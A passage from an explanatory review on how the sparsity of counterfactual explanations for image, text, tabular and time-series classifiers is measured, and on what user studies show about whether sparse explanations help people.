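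Since both methods used an L1 cost, the difference seems to come from the algorithm. But a count at one threshold can't show whether ROAR made 28 substantial changes or a few substantial ones and many just above 0.01. The size of a 0.01 change also depends on the units. It would be under four days for an age in years and a penny for an income in pounds. Kyaw and colleagues also tried a threshold based on percentage change, which made little difference to their results.

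Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) instead use a rule that depends on the classifier. Their method restores features to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, for as long as the counterfactual stays valid. The count then includes only the changes needed for validity, although restoring the features in a different order might leave a different set.

Hoyer sparsity avoids a threshold by comparing two norms. For an edit δ with d coordinates, it is:

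$$H(\delta) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The ratio of L1 to L2 is 1 when only one coordinate changes and √d when all of them change equally, so the score runs from 1 for the sparsest edit to 0 for the densest. The table applies it to the four edits found earlier for slopes of (4, 2, 1, 1):

| p | Edit | Any change | Changes of at least 0.1 | Changes of at least 0.3 | L1 size | Hoyer sparsity |
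|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | (0.91, 0.23, 0.06, 0.06) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The strict count is four for each of the last three edits, although the second edit changes little beyond one feature. Hoyer sparsity and a well-chosen threshold both distinguish these three edits. With a threshold of 0.3, the first two edits look equally sparse.

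Hoyer sparsity has two weaknesses of its own. Doubling an edit doubles both norms and leaves the score unchanged, so an invisible edit can score as well as an obvious one. The score also depends on how many unchanged features the description includes. If we add 12 features that the last edit does not change, d rises from 4 to 16 and the score rises from 0 to 0.67. Scores from descriptions of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

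The area of a mask measures how much of the picture a method replaces, regardless of how much the pixel values change. A mask that blurs a clear sky may cover half the picture and barely change its values, while a mask that covers 2% of the picture may remove an eye.

### Changing the coordinates

Take a row of four pixels. Instead of listing their values, we can describe them by their overall brightness and three differences: the left pair against the right pair, the first pixel against the second, and the third against the fourth. This is the Haar transform, the simplest of the wavelet transforms, which describe a signal by its variation at several scales. With the usual scaling, two edits look like this:

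| Edit | In pixels | In Haar coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| All four brighter | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
| First pixel brighter | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0) |

The edit that is dense in pixels is sparse in Haar coordinates, and the edit that is sparse in pixels now changes three numbers. Both have an L2 size of 0.2 in both coordinate systems, because this transform rotates the axes, which preserves Euclidean length. An L2 penalty therefore leads to the same edit in either system, but an L1 or L0 penalty doesn't, so the choice of coordinates affects which explanation the search finds as well as how sparse it looks.

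This can repair the earlier cat and dog example, in which an average cat image has to lose 50 units of total brightness to reach the decision boundary. In pixels, darkening the whole image evenly and turning a few pixels black both have an L1 size of 50, but turning a few pixels black has a smaller L0 size. If one coordinate is overall brightness, scaled as in the Haar transform, the even change alters that coordinate by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone. It is then the best edit under both penalties, and it describes the classifier correctly.

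Any edit is sparse in some set of coordinates, because we can point the first axis in the direction of the edit. The diffusion autoencoder's single move across the decision boundary changes only one coordinate if that direction is an axis, even though it can change several attributes of a face at once. Sparsity is informative only if someone fixed the coordinates before seeing the edit and each coordinate means something to the reader.

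### Edges and textures

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to masks in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. They use shearlets, relatives of wavelets that also record direction, so a few large numbers can describe a long edge. Their method, ShearletX, searches for a mask over these numbers instead of pixels, and an L1 penalty makes the mask keep few of them.

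Masks over pixels usually need a smoothness penalty to prevent artefacts, but a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern from its immediate surroundings. ShearletX drops the smoothness penalty. Its explanations consist of a few edges, textures and smooth areas from the original picture, so an explanation could keep the stripes on an animal and discard the shading between them. The paper reports better results than earlier mask methods, though on measures it introduced. Sparsity is still counted in pieces of visual structure here, and a reader has to work out what a retained edge belongs to.

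### Attributes

A generative model can provide coordinates closer to how people describe pictures. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trains an image generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain, so that the generator's internal coordinates capture what affects the decision. The method, StylEx, then shifts one coordinate at a time across many images and keeps the coordinates that change the classifier's output most. For a classifier of cats and dogs, these included coordinates that control the opening of the mouth or the shape of the ears. Shifting just one of them changes many pixels.

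Other papers leave the edit as it is and count the changed attributes afterwards. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) lists the mean number of attribute changes as a measure of sparsity, alongside pixel distance. This mean appears in the "attributes changed" column of the earlier tables.

The number of attributes an edit changes depends on which attributes have labels. CelebA has separate labels for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, so one convincing smile can count as three changes. A method that changes 1.2 attributes on average may be more precise than one that changes 2.8, or its smiles may be too faint to raise the cheeks. Replacing the wall behind the face may not change the count at all.

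### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

Attribute labels exist for faces but not for most other images. A sparse autoencoder learns coordinates from unlabelled data. It rewrites another network's internal features as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active for any one input, and then rebuilds the features from that list. Researchers treat each number as a candidate concept and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

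*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain classifiers of cancer tissue. Each microscope slide is divided into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. A pathology network describes every tile with 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder expands these to 12,288, with an L1 penalty to keep most of them at zero. To turn normal tissue into a tumour, the method picks the concept most characteristic of tumour slides, giving more weight to tiles that matter more to the classifier.

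Although the method picks only one concept, the edit changes many. It moves the tile's whole list 90% of the way towards a prototype, which is the average list of the ten tiles where the concept is strongest. If the tile's list is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the prototype is (0, 0, 3, 1), the edited list is (0.2, 0.1, 2.7, 0.9), so all four concepts have changed. A decoder turns the edited list back into features. The method mixes these with the original features in a ratio of one to nine, and a diffusion model then draws the new tile.

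Qin and colleagues tried changing only the chosen concept, which would be sparse in these coordinates, but this often produced artefacts or unintended changes. Six pathologists, who did not know which method had produced each image, made 60 assessments of how plausible the results looked. In 55, they rated the prototype edit above both the single-concept edit and a version that drew each part of the tissue separately. This is good evidence about realism, but it doesn't show which edit better describes the classifier.

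The number of tiles edited gives a third answer about sparsity:

| Intended change | Tissue tiles edited | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | about 6% | close to 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | about 25% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | close to 1 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

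Each of these explanations refers to one concept but changes many coordinates. The area they cover ranges from 1% of the tissue to all of it. A large area is not necessarily a fault, since signs of disease can be spread across a whole slide.

Single-concept edits work better when the concepts are cleanly separate. Bender and colleagues tested DiDAE on artificial images that each contain about four three-digit numbers. Switching off one concept removed one number and left its neighbours intact. For natural photographs, they used a public dictionary of 6,144 concepts, and changing one concept within the range of values seen in real images often couldn't flip the decision. They therefore allow pairs of changes, lowering one concept and raising another.

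A sparse description does not guarantee a sparse edit. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to time series and directly penalises the number of active concepts. A concept counts as active only above a threshold that the network learns for that concept. The penalty limits how many concepts are active in each description, but not how many differ between two descriptions. In the tissue example, the original and the prototype each had two active concepts but shared none, so they differed in all four.

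### Time steps and channels

A recording from several sensors has two natural units, the moment and the channel. Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series*, count cells, each of which is one channel at one time step. Their method, SPARCE, trains a generator to produce edits, with one network checking that the results look real and the classifier checking that they reach the target class. Three further terms penalise the L1 size of the edit, the number of cells changed, and the jumps between the changes at successive time steps:

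$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{jerk}} = \sum_{t} \|\delta^{t+1} - \delta^{t}\|_2$$

The last term smooths the change, as total variation does for a mask. A spike of 1 in a single cell changes one cell and has a jerk of 2, while raising a whole channel by 1 changes every time step in it and has a jerk of 0. Reducing the smoothness term can therefore increase the number of changed cells.

SPARCE changed 22% to 30% of the cells on three datasets, compared with 100% for each of three rival methods. One dataset contained phone-sensor recordings of people walking, jogging and using stairs, with 12 channels over 100 time steps, so 22% is about 264 cells. Those cells could fill fewer than three complete channels, or they could be scattered across every channel and time step. Other methods avoid this ambiguity by allowing changes only in one continuous stretch of time, or by limiting how many channels can change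 but not how many time steps.

The L0 penalty seems to have contributed little to the sparsity. The table gives the share of cells changed with different penalties switched on:

| Data | L1 only | L1 and L0 | L1 and jerk | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball catching | 32% | 33% | 28% | 27% |
| Phone sensors | 22% | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Moving box (synthetic) | 26% | 35% | 29% | 30% |

Adding L0 regularisation to L1 never reduced the count. Lang and colleagues attribute most of the sparsity to the generator's last layer, which produces two numbers for each cell, sets negative ones to zero, and subtracts the second from the first. Any pair of negative numbers therefore gives an edit of exactly zero, whereas an ordinary output layer would have to output exactly zero itself.

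The rival methods' 100% is easy to beat, because their output layers almost never produce an exact zero and the count included every nonzero change. The synthetic data provide better evidence, because Lang and colleagues knew which cells determined the class. The cells that SPARCE changed overlapped with these much more than the cells that the rival methods changed, and SPARCE did even better on this test without the L0 and jerk penalties.

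### Words and table columns

For text, the word seems an obvious unit because it either changes or doesn't, so no threshold is needed. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing*, mask some of the words in a text and have a language model fill the gaps so that the classifier chooses a different label. Their method, MiCE, searches for the smallest share of masked words that changes the label. It measures the edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. On film reviews, it flipped nearly every prediction by changing about a fifth of the words.

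Changing a fifth of a 200-word review means changing 40 words, but 40 changes would be far too many for a loan application. Counting edited words also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Replacing "good" with "great" counts as one edit, as does replacing it with "terrible", and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence.

Differences in units may explain some of the disagreement about how sparse an explanation should be. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that most papers do not give an ideal number of changes, and that the few that do give figures ranging from one or two to between 8 and 30. One paper it cites for the higher range, by Martens and Provost, explains decisions about documents, where the features are words.

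Even in a table, the number of changes depends partly on how the columns are defined. In the German credit data that Kyaw and colleagues use, personal status and sex form one feature with five possible values. An edit from "male and single" to "female and divorced" counts as one change, though it alters two facts about the person. If the software stores each value as a separate yes/no column, the same edit changes two columns, because the old value's column switches to no and the new value's column switches to yes.

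*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scores categorical and numerical features separately, counting changes to the former and measuring the L1 size of changes to the latter. This avoids deciding how many pounds of income equal a change of occupation, but it gives two scores, which may rank methods differently.

### When a score rewards the wrong edit

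Sparsity scores usually cover only the counterfactuals that succeeded, which favours methods that often fail. Suppose half of 100 applicants need one change and the other half need four. A method that succeeds for everyone averages 2.5 changes, while one that succeeds only for the first half averages 1. The 2021 reinforcement learning paper warns of this problem and adds that comparing methods only on the inputs where all of them succeed can still favour one that specialises in single-feature changes. A more informative measure would be the share of all inputs that each method flips with at most one change, at most two, and so on. In the example, both methods would flip 50% with one change, but only the first would reach 100% with four.

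The October 2026 comparison by Bender and colleagues shows how far sparsity and success can diverge. They compute Hoyer sparsity in only two coordinates for each dataset. For the simple Square images, these are the brightness of the square and of the background, read directly from the pixels. For CelebA, they are blondness and maleness, as judged by a separate network. A flip is confirmed if it also works on a second classifier.

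| Method | Square, sparsity | Square, confirmed flips | CelebA, sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 87.7 | 6.9% | 35.3 |
| SCE | 84.0 | 92.1% | 29.5 |
| DiME | 78.6 | 8.0% | 47.4 |
| ACE | 78.3 | 1.2% | 46.7 |
| DiDAE | 75.5 | 81.9% | 61.1 |

Hoyer sparsity ignores the size of a change, so a barely visible change gets a good score if it lies mostly along one axis. On Square, the method with the best sparsity score produces confirmed flips on fewer than 7% of images. On CelebA, DiME has the second-best score, although most of its flips fail on the second classifier.

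With only two coordinates, moderate scores also mean little. Edits in random directions would average about 34 out of 100, so FastDiME's 35.3 on CelebA is no better than chance by this measure and SCE's 29.5 is slightly worse. DiDAE's 61.1 is the score of an edit whose smaller change is 18% of its larger one. But Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the network used to measure blondness and maleness was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, which favours their method. On tissue images, where the dictionary was built without labels, DiDAE scored 31.5 and DiME 47.6.

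A sparse edit can also fail because of how the classifier works. If a classifier relies about equally on hair colour and sex, changing only one leaves the other as evidence for the original class. Bender and colleagues found that the decision then flips only about half the time. Changing both flips it reliably but lowers the sparsity score, so a method that always gets high sparsity scores on such a classifier may be leaving out half of what the decision depends on.

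Measures of image quality can give better scores to weak edits too, as FID does in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues on ordinary photographs. The 2025 latent diffusion paper also lists COUT, which adds the changed pixels to the original image group by group and tracks the probabilities of the old and new classes. COUT accounts for the classifier's response, but a few adversarial pixels that flip the decision early would score very well.

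A method also has an advantage when it is scored on the quantity it was built to minimise. SPARCE's training penalises L1 size, the number of cells and jerk, and its evaluation measures all three, while two of the competing methods were trained with only the L1 penalty. L1 size is the fairer comparison because those two methods also minimised it. SPARCE's L1 size was lower, at 0.09 against 0.12 for the best competing method on ball catching, and 0.40 against 0.59 on the synthetic data.

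## Do people find sparse explanations more useful?

A sparsity score counts the changes in an explanation without testing whether people understand it. *RecourseBench* (2026), which compares methods that advise rejected applicants, treats changes to fewer features as better because they are "cognitively and operationally simpler". For images, Bender and colleagues used Hoyer sparsity as the measure of understandability in their October 2026 comparison, so a sparse explanation counts as understandable even if no reader understands it.

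Researchers can test whether people find sparse explanations more useful by asking which explanations they prefer, or by asking them to predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs, which tests whether they understand the classifier. The two methods can give different results, and most of the evidence is about preference.

### How people correct an image

Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to make their own counterfactuals for 50 handwritten MNIST digits that a convolutional network had misclassified. The students saw the network's label and the correct one (for example, 3 and 5) and used a drawing tool to add or erase pixels. Half were told to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half to make "the smallest possible changes needed". In a pilot with no instruction about the size of the changes, five students corrected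 30 misclassified doodles from QuickDraw, a collection of 20-second sketches of everyday objects.

Four methods then produced counterfactuals for the same images. Min-Edit uses Wachter and colleagues' search with an L1 distance. CEM-PN is Dhurandhar and colleagues' elastic-net method, and VLK adds a term that pulls the result towards typical examples of the target class. Revise searches the latent space of a generative model, with an L1 penalty on the change to the image.

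On the digits, the students made significantly larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK in both L1 and L2. Revise's edits were larger than the students' in L1 and about the same size in L2. Students who had to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the other group, but still larger ones than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits to each image before comparing them with the machine edits. Averaging can't have made the students' edits look larger, because the L1 or L2 size of an average edit is never greater than the average size of the individual edits.

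The edits also differed in content. When the network took a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the methods changed a few pixels too slightly to see or found no counterfactual at all. Adding rotor blades is a large edit in pixels but a sparse one in parts of a helicopter. The next table shows how confident the network was in the correct label, averaged over runs with random parts of the network switched off:

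| Edits by | What the method keeps small | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | L1 size | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | L1 and squared L2 size | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | L1 and squared L2 size, distance from typical examples | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | L1 size, searching in latent space | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | – | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the target class. But the students drew counterfactuals and never chose between two explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which kind people prefer to read. They were asked to help the program, and the surest way to do that was to draw an unmistakable 5. In the procedure as described, the students weren't told when the label had changed, so those aiming for the smallest change had to guess how much was enough. They also couldn't easily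 use a drawing tool to spread a faint change over hundreds of pixels.

The students also couldn't know what the network relied on, so their edits show what they think makes a 5. The network may use something quite different, so a machine edit that looks worse could still reflect what the network uses more accurately.

### One change or several?

Research with tables of named features comes closer to testing the effect of the number of changes. According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, the early user studies that found a general benefit from counterfactuals used only counterfactuals that changed a single feature, so they couldn't show whether more changes would help or hurt. The paper also describes a series of studies that varied the typical number of changes, in which people rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one.

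Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, asked online participants which of two explanations they found more satisfying, and why. About 120 people took part, and each made 12 choices. The explanations came from DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' method, which looks for small changes; from FACE, which picks a real example from the data; and from a new method that falls between the two.

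| Data | Choices | Reason given: more detail or more changes | Reason given: fewer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 430 | 28 | 2 |
| Census income | 573 | at least 40 | 8 |

Most people who mentioned the amount of change wanted more of it. One rejected an explanation because it had too few changes to lift someone's income above $50,000 a year. But people gave these reasons for only about 7% of their choices, and they did not significantly prefer any method on either dataset. On a third dataset, of artificial yes/no data about lung cancer, people preferred DiCE to FACE (p = 0.014). Williams and colleagues suggest that small changes were less likely to include features that people would hate to change. The preference for DiCE was the only significant result in nine comparisons between methods, and the test treated each person's 12 choices as independent, so it is weak evidence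 for either side.

However, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online participants saw 20 imaginary loan rejections, each with two possible remedies. The loans had five features (income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested). Participants chose the remedy with fewer changes in about 69% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The two remedies also differed in which features they changed and by how much, so the number of changes may not have been the reason. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues, which found that people's willingness to accept such advice was unrelated to its sparsity.

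The largest of these studies found no general relationship between sparsity and people's ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each counterfactual appeared as a table with the changed features highlighted, and about 24 people rated it for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85, the correlation between the number of changed features and the combined rating was between −0.1 and 0.1.

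The results differed between datasets, however. For mushrooms, several measures of the size of the change, including the number of features changed, correlated negatively with ratings such as satisfaction (−0.38 to −0.64). Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer explanations that covered more of the features important to the model, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations.

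The direction of the mushroom result is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale before the analysis. If they used the answers as recorded, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes.

### Do people learn more from the explanations they prefer?

Asking people whether an explanation is understandable doesn't test whether they understood it. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 non-experts one of three interfaces for exploring counterfactuals, with settings that were fixed, varied at random or controlled by the participant. People with fixed settings reported the best understanding, but a test found no difference in understanding between the groups. Delaney and colleagues describe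 a more worrying study of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Counterfactuals didn't help people predict the app's advice, yet people followed it even when it was wrong.

Some studies measure learning, but they vary something other than the number of features changed. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) report that, in an abstract setting, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. This is the best evidence for small edits, but it concerns distance rather than sparsity.

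Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured how accurately people predicted the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. Accuracy was higher for units of alcohol than for body weight or the duration of drinking. That suggests counting changes is too simple, since one change to a hard-to-follow feature may take more effort to understand than changes to two easy ones. Warren and colleagues leave open how many categories people can keep track of.

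None of these studies measured how the number of changed features affects people's accuracy or speed in predicting a classifier's output. The claim that fewer changes are easier to understand therefore rests mainly on intuition and mixed evidence about which explanations people prefer.

### One change that nobody could make

Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, describe a 21-year-old loan applicant who could get a different decision with a credit history of 15 years instead of 3. The explanation is valid and changes only one feature, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six.

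Their original measure of sparsity can produce an explanation like this. The measure, called the sparse explanation value, is the smallest number of features whose values must be replaced with those of a reference to change the decision. The reference is a typical member of the other class, usually its average. A reference far from the applicant tends to make the count smaller, because copying a single extreme value can be enough to change the decision.

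Their main remedy is to use several references. They group accepted applicants into clusters and compare each rejected applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster. If the resulting profile is still rare among accepted applicants, the method copies more features from the reference until the profile is common. The extra changes make the explanation more believable but less sparse. For the 21-year-old, the method might also raise the age to 40, which would make the profile realistic without improving the advice.

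Two other versions try to keep the count low. One moves the reference slightly if that reduces the number of changes. The other works only for decision trees, where it treats every branch that ends in acceptance as a possible reference and takes the one that requires the fewest changes. The table shows their results for one rejected applicant, with changed values in bold:

| Reference | External risk score | Satisfactory accounts | Share of credit limit used | Accounts never overdue | Changes |
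|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original applicant) | 69 | 10 | 117% | 90% | – |
| Overall average | **72.65** | **21.47** | **22%** | 90% | 3 |
| Nearest cluster | **81** | **26** | **12%** | 90% | 3 |
| Adjusted reference | **78** | 10 | **9%** | 90% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 69 | 10 | 117% | **100%** | 1 |

The clusters are meant to bring the reference closer, but for this applicant all three changed values move further than they do with the overall average. The one-change explanation has a different problem, because a realistic profile is not always one the applicant could reach. The new profile may be realistic, since many people have never missed a payment, but someone with an overdue account on record can't go back and pay on time.

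People may reject a change they could make because it is too large. In their main study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people, took a remedy each person had accepted, and made it gradually more demanding until the person rejected it. One participant ruled out an income rise above 20% because it would require a new job. Another rejected any credit score target above 780 because it would take years of punctual payments. The researchers also estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. In 80.2% of cases, people chose the option with the lower estimated difficulty over the one with the smaller unweighted L1 distance. For advice, the effort each change requires seems to matter more than the unweighted total of the changes.

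Sun and colleagues judge credibility by how common similar people are in the data. This is a reasonable stand-in for what readers believe, because Förster, Hühn and colleagues report in *User-centric explainable AI* that people find a counterfactual coherent if its scenario is realistic or typical. Sparse explanations can score very badly on a similar measure. *Improving Decision Sparsity* reports that, on census data, DiCE changed an average of 2.19 features but produced far less typical people than Growing Spheres, which changed 14. However, Sadiku and colleagues included typicality in the search and produced typical wines with only two changes.

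Sun and colleagues also cite the experiment with digits and doodles as evidence that people find comparisons with typical examples more intuitive. The students drew images that resembled typical examples, but they never judged such a comparison, and the experiment did not involve loans.

### Do findings from tables apply to images?

A table lists each changed feature with its old and new values, but someone comparing two photographs has to find the changes and work out what they mean. A preference for two or three changes could carry over to images only if the changes are visible parts or attributes, such as a beard or hair colour, and these studies didn't test that.

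The smallest or sparsest pixel edit to an image isn't always the best one to look at. In the earlier study with 18 participants, L1 edits came last for realism, meaning and subtlety. Some of the methods' edits to doodles were too faint for a reader to learn much from, as are many of the edits that DiME and ACE make to faces.

An edit can also be visible but uninformative. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) compared methods on a classifier that decides whether a face is young. A trivial explanation makes the face look younger or older. The method that changed the fewest attributes, 3.74 on average, gave a non-trivial explanation in 5% of cases, compared with 51% for a method that changed 4.58 attributes. These scores were computed without asking people which explanations they learned more from.

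The few image studies that test understanding compare different kinds of explanation. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues review, people shown counterfactual regions of bird photographs were 77.8% accurate, compared with 74.3% for those shown another kind of highlighted region and 71.1% for those given no explanation. With only 26 participants, neither difference was statistically significant. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), people predicted a classifier's decisions after seeing counterfactuals, images with only irrelevant features changed, or both.

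A direct test would use the same photographs and classifier and vary only how many visible features the edit changes. Participants would then predict the classifier's decisions on new photographs, and researchers would record their accuracy and response time. The test would also need some edits that leave out a feature the classifier uses, because a short explanation might be quick to read but still lead people to the wrong prediction.

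## What do the changes reveal about the features a classifier relies on?

Counterfactuals have exposed a fault in a classifier that nobody had planted. When Boreiko and colleagues made L1.5 edits towards the class "Granny Smith", text-like marks kept appearing, which led them to the watermarks on photographs of that class. In one example, the robust network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.95 for the original photograph and "Granny Smith" a probability of 0.94 after the edit.

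They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class, 53 of them from one picture agency, iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked photographs, but apparently none has such a large share from a single agency. When they added the iStockphoto watermark to the original pepper image and changed nothing else, the network labelled it "Granny Smith" with a probability of 0.65.

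### From a suspicion to evidence

The evidence that the network relied on watermarks came from the pasting test described earlier, in which the ordinary ResNet-50's precision for "Granny Smith" fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. The edits alone could not establish this, because the marks only resembled text and the search might have produced them for some other reason.

Even that result needs a comparison, because the watermark made the networks worse at recognising everything. As before, assume 30 test photographs for each class, or 30,000 in all. Every wrong label is a false identification of some class, so the total number of new errors gives the average increase per class:

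| Network | Accuracy, before → after | New false identifications, average class | New false identifications, "Granny Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 2.1 | 13 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 4.1 | 19 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 0.8 | 10 |

"Granny Smith" gained between 5 and 13 times as many false identifications as the average class. That supports the explanation, but other classes may also have gained many. Boreiko and colleagues mention bows, safety pins and reels, whose photographs contain lines like those in the watermark. Apples have no such lines, so the watermarked training photographs remain the most likely cause. Pasting different text of the same size and opacity would have strengthened the case.

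Edits towards "white shark" often contained grid-like patterns, but edits towards "tiger shark" and "hammerhead" did not. In one photograph of a coral reef, the edit towards "tiger shark" added a shark coming in from the left, while the edit towards "white shark" added only a grid. Many of the training photographs of white sharks show parts of the photographer's protective cage.

Comparing the three shark classes is a useful control, because if the search tended to draw grids in general, it would have affected all three. But Boreiko and colleagues do not report adding cages to other photographs as a test, so the evidence for cages is weaker than for the watermark. They also saw human fingers and faces in edits towards "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera. Researchers already knew about that bias, so it served as a check on the method.

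The reef photograph contained neither a shark nor a cage, so a map of important pixels, which can only highlight what is already in the picture, could not have revealed these features. A counterfactual can add them. The choice of penalty still mattered, since the L1 edits had failed to reveal them.

### A cue that counts but does not appear

A penalty can also hide a feature the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + 0.9x₂ and must rise by 1 to change the decision. An L1 penalty gives the edit (1, 0), which leaves x₂ unchanged, because using x₂ alone would take a slightly larger change, 1.11. A squared L2 penalty just weak enough to let the decision flip changes both features, giving about (0.55, 0.50).

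The L1 edit is valid and as sparse as possible, but it omits a cue that counts nine-tenths as much as the one it changes. It is also unstable. If retraining raised the second slope from 0.9 to 1.1, the L1 edit would jump to (0, 0.91) and the explanation would switch to the other cue. The L2 edit would shift only slightly, to (0.45, 0.50).

Both edits show how the score responds near one input, but not how often a feature matters in practice. If x₂ hardly varied in real data, it would rarely affect a decision, however steeply the score changed with it.

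### When either cue is enough

Masks can leave out a cue for a different reason. Suppose that a classifier recognises birds by their heads and wings, and that the head takes up less of the picture. The table gives the smallest mask that works for three possible rules:

| What the classifier needs | Deletion hides | Preservation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The head | head | head |
| Either the head or the wings | head and wings | head |
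| Both the head and the wings | head | head and wings |

If either cue is enough, deletion has to remove both but preservation can keep just one, as in the earlier photograph of two dogs. If the classifier needs both cues, hiding only the head changes the decision, while preservation has to keep both.

A deletion mask that covers only the head therefore fits the first and third rules, and a preservation mask that keeps only the head fits the first and second. Only the two masks together can identify the rule. When only one cue is necessary, the size penalty selects the smaller one, even if the larger one affects the score more.

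If either of two cues is enough for the classifier to predict "bird", an edit that produces this prediction has to add only one cue, but an edit that reverses it has to remove both. Searching in both directions therefore reveals more than searching in one.

An experiment in the October 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues suggests that redundancy can also occur inside the network. They tried to stop a simple classifier from using an irrelevant cue by deleting the cue's direction from the image representation that the classifier took as input. On the Square images, this removed 53.4% of the classifier's error on balanced test data, while retraining it on counterfactuals removed 84.7%. On faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the irrelevant cue was the person's sex, the figures were 22.6% and 70.6%.

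Bender and colleagues attribute the gap to the representation spreading a concept over several redundant directions. The results come from single runs, and retraining may also help in other ways. But if they are right, an edit along one direction can visibly change a cue without capturing every way the classifier uses it.

### Four sources of the same pattern

Whether an edit is sparse or dense can depend on the penalty, the coordinates, the search procedure and the classifier. The table illustrates all four with the two-cue score. Its first row uses an L1 search on the original features, and each later row changes one factor.

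| What is different | Edit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) |
| Penalty: squared L2 instead of L1 | (0.55, 0.50) |
| Coordinates: L1 on the sum and difference of the two features | (0.53, 0.53) |
| Search: a mask protects the first feature | (0, 1.11) |
| Classifier: the second slope is 0.1 instead of 0.9 | (1, 0) |

Three changes to the method produce three different edits for the same classifier. In the last row, the classifier has almost stopped using the second cue, but the L1 edit is unchanged. The L2 penalty would have made this change obvious, because the edit would have gone from (0.55, 0.50) to (0.99, 0.10).

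A sparse edit is better evidence about the classifier when the penalty did not favour sparsity. In a linear model, an L2 edit is a scaled copy of the gradient, so if the edit is concentrated on a few features, the gradient must be too. An L1 edit would be concentrated on a few features even if the gradient were not.

The sparsity of an explanation can come from the classifier. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied the same explanation method, Integrated Gradients, to networks trained in different ways. The method scores each feature's contribution to the output. Networks trained to resist small L∞ changes to their inputs had sparser scores than both conventionally trained networks and networks trained with an L1 penalty on their weights.

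The reason is easy to see for a straight-line score. If an attacker can change every feature by ε, the worst attack lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x - \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

Training against such attacks therefore works like an L1 penalty on the slopes and can drive the slopes of weak features to zero. An L2 edit to an input of the resulting classifier would be sparse because the classifier uses few features. The proof covers only single-layer networks, but the same effect appeared in experiments on deeper ones.

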